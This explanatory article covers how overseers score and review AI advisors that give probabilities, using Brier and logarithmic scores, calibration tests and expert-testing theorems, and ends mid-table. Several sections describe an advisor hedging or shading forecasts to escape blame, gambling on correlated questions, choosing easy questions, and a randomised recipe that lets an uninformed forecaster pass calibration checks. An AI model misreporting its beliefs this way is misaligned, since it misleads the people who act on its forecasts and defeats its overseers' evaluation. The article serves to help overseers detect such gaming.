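# Judging AI advisors that answer in probabilities: scoring rules, case review and strategic hedging

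## Why one wrong forecast proves little about the forecaster

People who have to act under uncertainty often ask for the probability of an event, such as rain, a recession or a bankruptcy. An advisor is a person or AI system that states such probabilities for others to act on. An overseer judges the advisor and decides whether to reward it, correct it or keep using it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on paid advice, separates three stages: advisors report what they know, a principal decides what to do, and an institution then evaluates and pays for the advice. The third stage is the hard one when the advice is a probability, because "10% likely" allows for either outcome, so neither can refute it.

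Suppose a manufacturer asks an AI advisor about one of its suppliers, and the advisor gives a 10% chance that the supplier will fail within the year. The manufacturer leaves its orders unchanged, and the supplier fails that autumn.

*Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) describes a similar system, a language model trained to estimate the probability of a supply shock in the following month from recent news. A shock was defined as a rise in a country's or product's disruption index of more than one standard deviation of its past monthly changes. Shocks occurred in 10.4% of the 452 test questions, which covered October 2025 to January 2026.

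The manufacturer's file records only that the advisor gave a 10% chance of failure and that the supplier failed. At least four explanations fit that record. The 10% estimate may have been sound, and the firm was unlucky. The advisor may have lacked information because nobody had shown it the supplier's unpaid tax bill. It may have been careless and overlooked the tax bill in the files it had received. Or it may have hedged, believing 1% but saying 10% so that a failure would look less embarrassing. Bad luck calls for no response, missing information for better data, carelessness for correction, and hedging for a change in how the firm judges its advisors.

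### What a single miss is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much that miss should raise our estimate that the advisor is careless. Suppose that 5% of advisors are careless and the rest are sound, and that events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time when the advisor is sound but 40% of the time when the advisor is careless. Before the failure, the odds that the advisor is careless are 1 to 19. The failure is four times as likely if the advisor is careless, so the odds become 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%.

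A firm that drops its advisor after one miss drops a sound one roughly five times in six. A second independent miss raises the odds that the advisor is unsound to 16 to 19 (about 46%), and a third raises them to 64 to 19 (about 77%).

These figures depend on the assumptions. If a fifth of all advisors were careless, one miss would raise the probability that this advisor is careless to 50%. If the careless advisor's 10% events happened only 15% of the time, one miss would raise that probability from 5% to about 7%.

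The misses also need to be independent. Two suppliers that fail because of the same port strike are closer to one miss than two. The overseer has to count the suppliers that didn't fail as well. Each one that was given a 10% chance of failure and kept operating is mild evidence in the advisor's favour, and three failures out of thirty such forecasts would put the chance that the advisor is careless below one in ten thousand. If a sound advisor gives 10% to twenty unconnected suppliers, at least one will fail 88% of the time, so a firm that reviews the advisor only after a failure will nearly always have a failure to review.

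How strongly a miss suggests carelessness also depends on the probability the advisor stated. If the advisor had said 1%, and events that careless advisors rate at 1% happened 20% of the time, a single failure would have raised the probability of carelessness from 5% to 51%. An advisor that expects its failures to be reviewed one at a time therefore has a reason to say 10% when it believes 1%.

### The forms hedging takes

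Hedging means stating a view that is vaguer, coarser or closer to the middle than the advisor's real belief. It is strategic when the advisor does it because of how others will judge the advice. Brier (1950) warned in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that weather forecasters could end up "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to work out the weather.

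Vague wording is the most familiar form of hedging. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to topple Castro's government in Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase reportedly meant 25%. Kennedy thought it meant something more hopeful, and the landing at the Bay of Pigs failed. A phrase that one reader takes to mean 25% and another 60% will fit any outcome. Some designers of AI forecasters forbid such wording. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, uses a system prompt under which "Uncertain" is not an answer and the model must express its uncertainty in its probabilities.

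Forecasters can also hedge with numbers, by giving probabilities too close to 50%. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, report that language models often forecast something like 60% when the true probability is 85%. In one reasoning trace, a model assessing whether a 14-year-old swimming record would survive another month wrote that it would lower its forecast from 98% to 97% "to hedge" against small unknowns. The usual correction is Platt scaling, which in its simplest form replaces a forecast p with pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). With a = 2, a forecast of 60% becomes 69%.

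Platt scaling doesn't always help, though. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), it raised the error of GPT-5.1's forecasts by 1.68%. Only some models give overly cautious probabilities, so an overseer can't apply the same correction to every model.

A third form is coarseness: the advisor uses only a few levels. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked the model Qwen3-32B to classify texts and state its confidence in each answer. Over one whole dataset it used eight distinct values, and more than half of its answers came with exactly 95%. This has a practical cost. A user who wanted 97.9% accuracy could get it by discarding the least confident 23.6% of answers, but to reach 98% the user had to discard 39.7%, because the model offered no level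 in between. When the researchers computed a finer figure from the probabilities the model had assigned to each digit, discarding 28.1% was enough. So the model did hold finer information, and its stated numbers threw that information away. (Nothing suggests a strategy here. Language models simply favour some numbers over others.)

Users also learn almost nothing from blanket disclaimers, because they come with nearly every answer. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) put mental health cases to 41 models and collected 35,055 answers. About 85% of the answers advised seeing a professional and 11% carried a disclaimer. One model attached disclaimers to 91% of its answers, while 21 models attached them to fewer than 2%.

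Disclaimers might still be useful if they appeared more often on dangerous answers. Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, checked this by entering ten descriptions of eye problems five times each. They judged 38% of DeepSeek R1's answers potentially harmful, and found almost no correlation between the share of answers with a disclaimer and the share with potential for harm. Ten cases is a small sample, but the result doesn't support treating a disclaimer as a sign that an answer is dangerous.

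### Why honest doubt looks the same

An overseer who sees a forecast of 60% can't tell whether the advisor believes 60% or believes 85% and reported a lower number. The overseer can't see the true probability either because, as Yuan and colleagues point out, people who judge forecasters observe only whether the event happened.

One of the examples that Alur and colleagues present as hedging may not be hedging. The question, from July 2024, was whether an index of US corporate bonds would be higher a month later. The model's forecast was 60%, and the index rose. But the historical frequency of a rising month, according to the model's reasoning, was about 61%, and a forecaster with no special insight into that month's bond market should answer roughly that. The model had lowered its first estimate from 62%, but its stated reasons were relevant to bonds, such as the risk of higher interest rates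 and thin summer trading. The swimming record is a better example because the model's stated purpose for that change was to hedge.

A long run of cases can show more than a single case can. If the events that an advisor puts at 60% happen 85% of the time, the advisor is underconfident, but the pattern doesn't show why. Alur and colleagues suspect that the underconfidence comes from training on human ratings of answers, which would make it a leftover habit rather than a choice made with the overseer in mind.

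### Calibration, informativeness and scores

An advisor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 10% of the events it gives a 10% chance do happen. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Suppose ten of 100 suppliers will fail. One advisor says 10% for every supplier. A second says 40% for twenty of them, of which eight fail, and 2.5% for the other eighty, of which two fail. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps a buyer decide where to find a backup. Its forecasts are more informative, meaning that they better separate events that happen from events that don't. An advisor that honestly can't tell which suppliers are at greater risk would forecast like the first, whose 10% was correct on average but far too low for the twenty suppliers in trouble.

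A scoring rule grades a stated probability against the outcome. The most common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. The advisor that gave the failed supplier a 10% chance of failing scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1. If the supplier had survived, the score would have been 0.01. Over the 100 suppliers, the first advisor averages 0.09 and the second 0.0675.

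The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the advisor gave to the actual outcome. It is −ln 0.1, about 2.30, for the failed supplier and −ln 0.9, about 0.11, for a survivor. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If a supplier fails after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98, not much more than the 0.81 for a forecast of 10%, but the logarithmic score doubles to 4.61. The logarithmic score is infinite if the forecast was zero.

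Some plausible scoring rules reward exaggeration. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus describes one such naive rule, in which the score is the probability given to the correct outcome, so higher is better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) calculates a forecaster's expected Brier and logarithmic scores when the true probability is 70%. The table adds the naive rule and a forecaster who claims certainty.

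| Stated probability (truth is 70%) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (lower is better) | Expected naive score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.764 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.70 |

Under the naive rule the best policy is to claim certainty. Under the other two, the best policy is to say 70%. That is the property statisticians call proper: stating one's real belief gives the best expected score. The rule is strictly proper if nothing else does as well. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let q be the advisor's real belief and p the number it states:

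Expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not contain p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q, so the honest number is the unique best choice.

By the same formula, an advisor that believes p but states q worsens its expected score by (p − q)². Stating 60% while believing 70% adds an average penalty of 0.01, and stating 97% while believing 98% adds 0.0001. Under a proper scoring rule, an advisor gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes, but small departures worsen that score very little.

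The Brier score also splits into two parts that match the two virtues. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) define the calibration part as the gap between forecasts and the frequencies that followed them, and the refinement part as the spread of outcomes within each group of equal forecasts. Lower is better for both, so an informative forecaster has a low refinement score.

The supply-chain test shows how a score splits into calibration and refinement. Turtel and colleagues compared their model with a baseline that used no news and always answered 14.9%, the rate of shocks in the training data. The baseline scored 0.0952. Since 10.4% of the test questions ended in a shock, the calibration part is (0.149 − 0.104)², or 0.002. The remaining 0.093 is refinement, which is the same for any forecaster who gives every question the same answer. Their trained model did better, at 0.0791.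 GPT-5, a general model from 2025 given the same news, scored 0.1203, which is worse than the baseline. A single forecast about furniture or waste could not have shown this.

Readers who compare scores across studies need to check which scale each study uses. Brier added up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, both rain and no rain, so his score runs from 0 to 2, and some later work does the same. For yes/no questions, his score is exactly double the usual version. On his scale, the forecast about the failed supplier scores 1.62, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. Brier's own example of ten rain forecasts averaged 0.19, which would be 0.095 on the usual scale.

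### Two ways of judging, and two things to answer for

An overseer can judge an advisor by a scored record or a case review. A scored record is the advisor's average score over many resolved questions, and the number of questions needed depends on how large a fault the overseer hopes to detect. A case review examines one piece of advice, usually after it went wrong. The reviewer can consider information that the score leaves out, such as which files the advisor had and how it used them. But a reviewer who knows the outcome is open to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a forecast by its result.

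An overseer can hold an advisor accountable for how accurate its forecasts turn out to be (outcome accountability) or for how it reached them, whatever happened afterwards (process accountability).

Turtel and colleagues trained their model on outcomes alone, with the logarithmic score as its reward. Afterwards, they had a second language model check the reasoning behind each forecast for six habits, including starting from a base rate, which is how often such events ordinarily happen. The share of answers that did so rose from 9% before training to 50% after. The second model checked only whether the reasoning mentioned a base rate, not whether it was the right one.

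A case review can serve either kind of accountability. The managers whose supplier failed can ask the advisor why it was wrong or whether it read the tax bill.

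## What a scored record can detect, and how many forecasts it takes

The average Brier score of a long record depends on how predictable the events were, how well the advisor distinguished likely events from unlikely ones, and how closely its percentages matched how often the events happened. An overseer can't separate these three factors using the average alone, but the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula in 1973 that separates them.

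### What an average score is made of

Take N forecasts and group them by the probability the advisor stated. In group k, let pₖ be the stated probability, nₖ the number of forecasts, and fₖ the share of them that ended in the event. Let f be the share over all N forecasts. Then

Average Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f).

The sum containing pₖ is the calibration error. The sum after the minus sign measures informativeness. It grows as the groups differ more from the overall average, and it lowers (improves) the score. The remaining term, f(1 − f), is the base uncertainty of the events, which no advisor can change.

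Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains this with almost no algebra by comparing three scores on the same questions. The first uses the advisor's own forecasts, the second uses corrected forecasts that replace pₖ with fₖ, and the third uses a constant forecast of f. The calibration error is how much the correction would improve the advisor's score. Informativeness is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the constant f, and the base uncertainty is the score of the constant f.

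Here is the formula applied to the two advisors from the earlier example, in which ten of 100 suppliers fail, and to a third advisor.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Informativeness | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every supplier | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 40% for twenty (8 fail), 2.5% for eighty (2 fail) | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0675 |
| The same two groups, stated as 30% and 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

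The advisor in the bottom row has the same information as the one above it but hedges its forecasts towards the average. The hedging appears as calibration error and does not change the advisor's informativeness.

The advisor in the top row always states the base rate. Its forecasts form a single group containing every supplier, and that group fails at exactly the stated rate, so its calibration error and informativeness are both zero. A buyer who already knew that a tenth of suppliers fail learns nothing from it.

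Such an advisor can even look better calibrated than a more useful one. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated. A second gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. Because 20% of the front-runners won rather than 10%, the second forecaster has a calibration error, though its forecasts are far more informative. The full Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the two correctly, at about 0.0085 for the second forecaster and 0.0099 for the first. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that overseers should test expertise with the Brier score and not with calibration alone, especially since a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee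 calibration.

A short record can make a well-calibrated advisor look miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated advisor makes 100 forecasts, ten each at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Chance alone will produce a calibration error of about 0.017 on average, the same as if the advisor had misstated every belief by 13 percentage points. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, applying the formula to a finite record also makes the score that correction could achieve look better than it is.

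### What shading costs, and how luck hides it

An advisor that shades its forecast worsens its expected Brier score by the square of the difference between the probability it believes and the one it reports. If it believes 90% and says 70%, its expected score rises by 0.04, from 0.09 to 0.13.

When the event happens, the shaded forecast scores 0.09 and the honest one 0.01; when it doesn't, they score 0.49 and 0.81. Shading therefore worsens the score by 0.08 nine times in ten and improves it by 0.32 the tenth time, a pattern hidden by the average. An overseer who reviews cases only after a miss will see only the improvement.

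Shading forecasts worsens a forecaster's score over a long record, but the effect can take hundreds of questions to show reliably. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with one who is always 10 percentage points off, on events with an even chance. The worse forecaster still comes out ahead 16% of the time over 100 questions, and 2% of the time over 400. When two forecasters typically differ by 10 percentage points, MacKay's rule of thumb is to treat a score gap of less than 0.02 over 100 questions as possible luck. MacKay won a University of York tournament for forecasting 64 World Cup matches by 0.002, and says the win was probably luck.

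Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, did a similar calculation for AI forecasters that try to beat prediction market prices. If the forecaster and the market typically differ by 15 percentage points on even-chance events, it takes about 350 resolved forecasts to detect an advantage of 0.02 in Brier score, and about 1,400 to detect 0.01. In their simulation, three forecasters with access to the underlying probabilities beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of those leads was statistically significant after about 350 forecasts.

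### How many forecasts expose a false number

An overseer who suspects one particular number has a more direct test than the average score: collect every case in which the advisor said 5%, and count how many of the events happened. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US standards institute, gives the formula that manufacturers use for counting defective parts. If the advisor says p and the true frequency is f, the number of forecasts needed is

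N = [(1.96 √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(f(1 − f))) / (f − p)]².

The 1.96 sets the chance of accusing an honest advisor at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of catching a false number at 80%. The formula approximates the count of events with a bell curve, and NIST recommends adding 1/|f − p| to the result to correct for that.

| Advisor says | True frequency | Forecasts needed | With the correction | Events by then |
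|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 33 | 38 | 30 |
| 5% | 10% | 185 | 205 | 19 |
| 1% | 2% | 979 | 1,079 | 20 |

Suppose an advisor states a probability of 5% in each of 185 forecasts. About nine of the events will happen if the 5% is honest, and about nineteen if the true probability is 10%. Luck can push the honest advisor's count up to about 15. An overseer who raises the alarm at 16 events will therefore catch a false 5% roughly four times in five, and will accuse an honest advisor a few times in a hundred.

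All of these forecasts must give the same probability. An advisor that says "1%" once a week would need almost 19 years to reach the 979 forecasts in the bottom row.

For rarer events, the number of forecasts needed becomes impractical. When the true risk is twice the stated one, the formula gives roughly 10 divided by the stated probability, which is 10,000 forecasts for a stated risk of 0.1% and 100,000 for 0.01%. In each case, about twenty disasters will have happened before the overseer can be reasonably sure that the risk is understated. Gross errors take fewer forecasts to detect. If the stated risk is 0.1% and the true risk is 1%, 300 forecasts are enough, with an alarm at the second disaster.

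A record without any disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked this out for tests in which people try to provoke an AI model into harmful answers, and the same arithmetic applies to forecasts. If the overseer is unsure whether the true disaster rate is 0.5% or 1%, it takes 458 cases without a disaster to cut the odds of the higher rate against the lower one by a factor of ten. If the choice is between 0.05% and 0.1%, it takes about 4,600. A single disaster is also weak evidence, since it at most doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate.

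Kaur proposes using a test that better separates dangerous models from safe ones instead of asking more questions. If 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones fail a test, one pass provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary test questions at a harm rate of 0.1%. For an advisor that forecasts rare disasters, the equivalent would be a check on the advice itself. An overseer could also score the advisor's forecasts of more common problems that tend to precede a disaster, such as late deliveries, but this assumes that skill at forecasting those problems carries over to forecasting disasters.

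### Why a long record may be worth little

The counts above assume independent outcomes, but suppliers that share a port or a lender tend to fail together. If every pair of outcomes in a group of n has correlation ρ, the group provides as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent outcomes. With ρ = 0.1, ten suppliers count as about five independent ones, and a thousand count as just under ten. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses the same formula to show that this number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large the group. Correlation matters less when the suppliers fall into many small, unrelated groups. With groups of ten and the same ρ, the number of forecasts needed rises from the table's 185 to about 350.

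Overseers can allow for this by calculating the margin of error group by group, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for tests of language models. *ForecastBench* (2024), which describes a public test of AI forecasters, instead treats the test's questions as independent. The paper acknowledges that this may make differences between models look more certain than they are, but says the test's wide range of topics should limit the problem.

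When many questions depend on the same event, a forecaster can also gamble. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of questions about US politics in 2025, with forecasts due before the 2024 election. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners. One that answers every question as if a particular candidate will win has about an even chance of an excellent score and otherwise scores badly. If the overseer keeps whichever of many advisors scores best, that advisor is likely to be a gambler who guessed right. Testing over several separate periods, each with a different starting date, makes such luck much harder to repeat.

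An advisor that picks its own questions can improve its average score without forecasting any better, by choosing more predictable events. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.25 on events with an even chance and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from different sets of events. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give every forecaster the same questions, fix the answers before a deadline, and subtract the market price's score on those questions.

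Overseers can also set the questions themselves, and automation has made this easy. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system of language models that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and later determined the answers. An expert checked 100 of the answers and found that two were wrong and two were for questions the system should have thrown out.

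Recording 2% of outcomes the wrong way round is acceptable for most purposes, but not for rare disasters. At that error rate, an event with a true probability of 0.1% will appear to have happened about 2.1% of the time, and nearly all of those recorded events will be mistakes. Under a proper scoring rule, an advisor that says 2.1% will then score better on average than one that correctly says 0.1%.

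The overseer's choice of which cases to score can do as much harm as the advisor's. In a simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015), an ideal forecaster competed with an "extremist" who added a large constant to every ideal forecast. Over all 10,000 cases, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the ideal forecaster. On the most extreme 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) concludes that forecasters who expect to be evaluated only after extreme events gain by exaggerating the chance of such events.

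Questions that resolve late distort a record in a similar way. Suppose an advisor gives each of 100 suppliers a 30% chance of failing within ten years, and four fail in the first year. Only those four questions have been settled, so in the record the advisor's "30%" events have happened 100% of the time. Paleka and colleagues found the same flaw in published tests of AI forecasters. One set included questions like whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have been settled that early only if the answer was yes. Their remedy is to score only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the scoring date. The record can't cover events whose outcomes never become clear.

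### Scores tied to the costs of decisions

A plain average also gives a forecast about a late parcel the same weight as one about a plant closure. The Brier score adds another distortion, because questions about rare events contribute so little to it. Paleka and colleagues consider 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but has no special insight into the rest averages 0.125. One who has no special insight into the rare events but cuts the error on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a lower, and therefore better, average of about 0.10.

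One solution is to measure a hedge by its effect on the decision. Suppose a backup supplier costs $20,000 and a failure without one costs $1 million. The manufacturer should then pay for the backup whenever the chance of failure is above 2%. If the advisor's estimate is 1% but it reports 10%, the manufacturer spends $20,000 to avoid an expected loss of $10,000, so the hedge costs it $10,000 on average. Reporting 60% instead of 85% costs nothing, because the manufacturer buys the backup either way.

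Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that every sufficiently regular proper score for yes/no events is a weighted sum of the avoidable losses at all possible decision thresholds, a theorem that *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score weights a threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a decision with a 1% threshold counts about 25 times as much as one with a 50% threshold. An overseer who picks a standard score therefore makes an assumption about the losses from wrong decisions, as *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) argues for weather forecasts.

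A score that uses only the firm's own threshold of 2% is proper but not strictly proper, because an honest forecast gets the best expected score but so does any other forecast on the same side of 2%. An advisor that believes 85% could therefore report 60% for years without affecting its score. This hedging is harmless until someone uses the forecast for a different decision.

In *ECUASn*, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) try to avoid tying the score to one threshold. Their metrics apply to systems that give an answer and a degree of uncertainty, where the user can accept or reject the answer. Rejecting an answer has a cost, such as the price of asking a human expert, and the metrics average over all the values this cost might take, weighted according to a setting called n. For open-ended questions, a wrong answer given with 99% confidence gets a penalty of 4.62 at n = 0 and 1.98 at n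 = 1. At 90% confidence, the penalties are 2.40 and 1.81. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

Measures of calibration alone are less closely aligned with the value of decisions. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) cites a proof by Schneider and colleagues that the most common such measure, expected calibration error, can't be aligned with a broad class of decision values.

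### Beating an advisor by its own calibration error

If the record shows that the advisor's "60%" means 85%, the overseer can read it as 85% and may not need to stop the hedging. Foster and Hart call this calibeating, which means producing forecasts whose Brier score beats the advisor's by the full amount of its calibration error.

In hindsight, calibration error is easy to remove without changing the informativeness. If it rained on 40% of the days for which the forecast was 70%, the correction is to replace each 70% with 40%. Foster and Hart proved that a simple rule also works in real time. The rule replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on the earlier occasions when the advisor gave that same forecast. Over a long record, the corrected forecasts achieve the full improvement, even if someone picks the forecasts and outcomes to defeat the method.

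Their example is a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who knows the pattern but says 75% for rainy days and 25% for dry ones, instead of 100% and 0%, has a calibration error of 1/16. After the forecaster has used each number once, the rule converts 75% to 100% and 25% to 0%.

The method undoes only consistent shading. Suppose an advisor believes 1% for half of the suppliers and 19% for the other half, but says 10% for all of them. The overseer can confirm that the 10% is calibrated, but can't recover the difference between the two halves from the record. The loss is 0.0081 per forecast, the same as for an advisor that believes 1% and says 10%, but here it is permanent. More generally, Zhu and Ebert write that statistical correction of weather forecasts can repair calibration but can't add informativeness.

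An advisor that uses many different numbers also takes longer to correct, because the overseer has to learn what each one means. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for the Brier score, the total excess error grows in proportion to the number of distinct forecast values times the logarithm of the number of rounds, and that no method can do better in general. An advisor that uses only eight percentages is therefore quick to correct, though such coarse forecasts may lose information.

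Foster and Hart's *Proper Calibeating* shows that a forecaster who is calibrated by the Brier standard is also calibrated under every other bounded proper score, but that a correction that achieves calibeating under the Brier score can fail to do so under another. It also shows that when the score comes from a particular decision, the calibration error equals the average amount users lose by taking the forecasts at face value instead of responding in the best way to how often the event happened at each stated probability. For the manufacturer, that is the money it would have saved by knowing that "10%" meant 1%. But learning what a small number means takes as long as catching a false one, and an overseer still needs about a thousand cases to tell whether "1%" means 1% or 2%.

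## Forecasters who can pass a test without being informative

An advisor that knows nothing about the events it forecasts can pass a calibration test, however many cases the test includes, and an advisor that knows a great deal can pass while hiding most of it. Economists and statisticians who work on these problems, under the name "expert testing", study what an overseer can learn from forecasts and outcomes when the advisor knows how the test works.

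The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that an advisor who always states the true probability, given everything that has happened so far, will be calibrated in the long run, whatever process produces the weather. Honest experts will therefore pass a long enough calibration test. The proof left open whether anyone else could pass it too.

### How an ignorant forecaster becomes calibrated

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informed. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee calibration by choosing forecasts partly at random. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), journals repeatedly rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because they thought the result couldn't be true, and it was published seven years after the first technical report.

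The randomness is essential. Suppose a forecaster follows a fixed rule, and an opponent who knows the rule controls the weather. The opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, so every forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points. A forecaster who chooses each forecast at random avoids this, because the opponent knows how likely each forecast is but not which one will be chosen.

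Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game against this opponent. If the forecaster knew the opponent's plan, including any coin tosses in it, they could easily be calibrated by announcing each day's probability, rounded to a convenient number. The forecaster doesn't know the plan, but von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that in a finite game where both players may randomise, a player with a good reply to every plan also has one randomised plan that works against all of them. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/N. That is 1,000 days for an expected error of 10 percentage points and 8,000 days for 5.

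This proves that a suitable plan exists but doesn't show how to construct it. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a recipe that a person could follow with pencil and paper. The forecaster uses only round numbers (0%, 10% and so on) and keeps a tally for each one, which is the number of rainy days that followed that forecast minus the number expected if the forecast were accurate. Suppose the forecaster has said 60% on 20 days, of which 15 were rainy, and 70% on another 20 days, of which 13 were rainy. The tally for 60% is 15 − 12 = +3, and the tally for 70% is 13 − 14 = −1.

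The forecaster now says 60% with probability 1/4 and 70% with probability 3/4, which makes the expected tally zero. If it rains, the record for 60% may get worse, but the record for 70% may get better. If it stays dry, the reverse applies. Either way, the expected worsening and improvement nearly cancel. Two such neighbouring numbers always exist unless some tally is exactly zero, in which case the forecaster states that number.

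Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", because the forecaster repairs its past record and predicts nothing. They add that nobody should be surprised when well-known forecasters are calibrated, though they don't suggest those forecasters use the recipe.

The recipe requires the random draw to stay hidden until the outcome is fixed. If forecasts leak and people react to them, the opponent's trick works again. Foster and Hart also have a version without randomness that works even if forecasts leak, but it meets only a looser standard of calibration that treats 69.9% and 70% as nearly the same forecast.

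### Why stricter tests fail too

An overseer could respond by also checking calibration on subsets of the forecasts. Suppose the weather repeats a pattern of two dry days and two rainy ones, and the forecaster always says 50%. The forecasts are calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days. But it always rains on the day after two dry days, so checking only those days would show that the forecasts for them are miscalibrated.

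Such checks don't solve the problem, because an ignorant forecaster can pass any countable list of them at once, even one that includes every check a computer program could carry out. This theorem is by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra, and Foster and Vohra (2011) describe it in *Calibration*, a survey of the field.

In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni went further and considered every possible pass/fail test, whether or not it involves calibration. His theorem has these assumptions:

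- The overseer sees only the stated forecasts and the outcomes, and gives a verdict after a fixed number of periods.
- An advisor who states the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever process produces the outcomes.
- The advisor knows the test and may choose forecasts at random.
- The overseer judges the advisor alone, without a rival.

Under these conditions, an advisor who knows nothing can also pass with probability at least 1 − ε, on every possible sequence of outcomes.

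An uninformed advisor can pass mainly because the test must pass every true expert. In a test with a single question and ε = 5%, the overseer can fail an advisor only when something happens that the advisor thought at most 5% likely, since any stricter rule would fail too many true experts. An advisor that says 50% therefore can't fail. An advisor can fail a longer test in more ways, but the minimax argument still applies. An advisor that knew the process could pass by announcing the true probabilities, so there is also one randomised plan that passes whatever the process is.

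Keeping the test secret doesn't help much, because an advisor can treat a random choice among known tests as one larger test. More data don't help either. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni removed the fixed time limit in 2008, and Eran Shmaya showed the same year that the result holds even for an infinite record (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013, *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*).

Setting a maximum Brier score doesn't solve the problem, because it breaks the assumption that a true expert will pass. If the limit were 0.20, a true expert forecasting coin tosses would fail with a score of 0.25. To set a fair limit, the overseer must already know how predictable the events are. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate one forecaster against an unknown process.

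These theorems show that a way to cheat exists, but using it may take far more computation than running the test. Lance Fortnow and Vohra found a test that is quick to run but that an ignorant advisor can pass only by factoring large numbers, which probably can't be done efficiently on ordinary computers. The outcomes in their test encode a number followed by its factors, and the advisor fails if it gave a low probability to a correct factorisation. For a test of plain calibration, though, the tally recipe is enough to pass.

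### What an informed advisor can hide

Overseers are more likely to face an informed advisor that gains from withholding some of what it knows than an advisor that knows nothing. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026) work out how much such an advisor can hide from an overseer who checks only calibration.

In Jain and Perchet's example, each day's weather has an 80% chance of being the same as the day before. A truthful forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A hedger blurs these forecasts to 60% and 40%, and an overclaimer states 100% and 0%. The Brier scores follow from the example's forecasts and weather.

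| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Calibration test | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | rain | dry | dry | dry | dry | dry | rain | rain | rain | rain | | |
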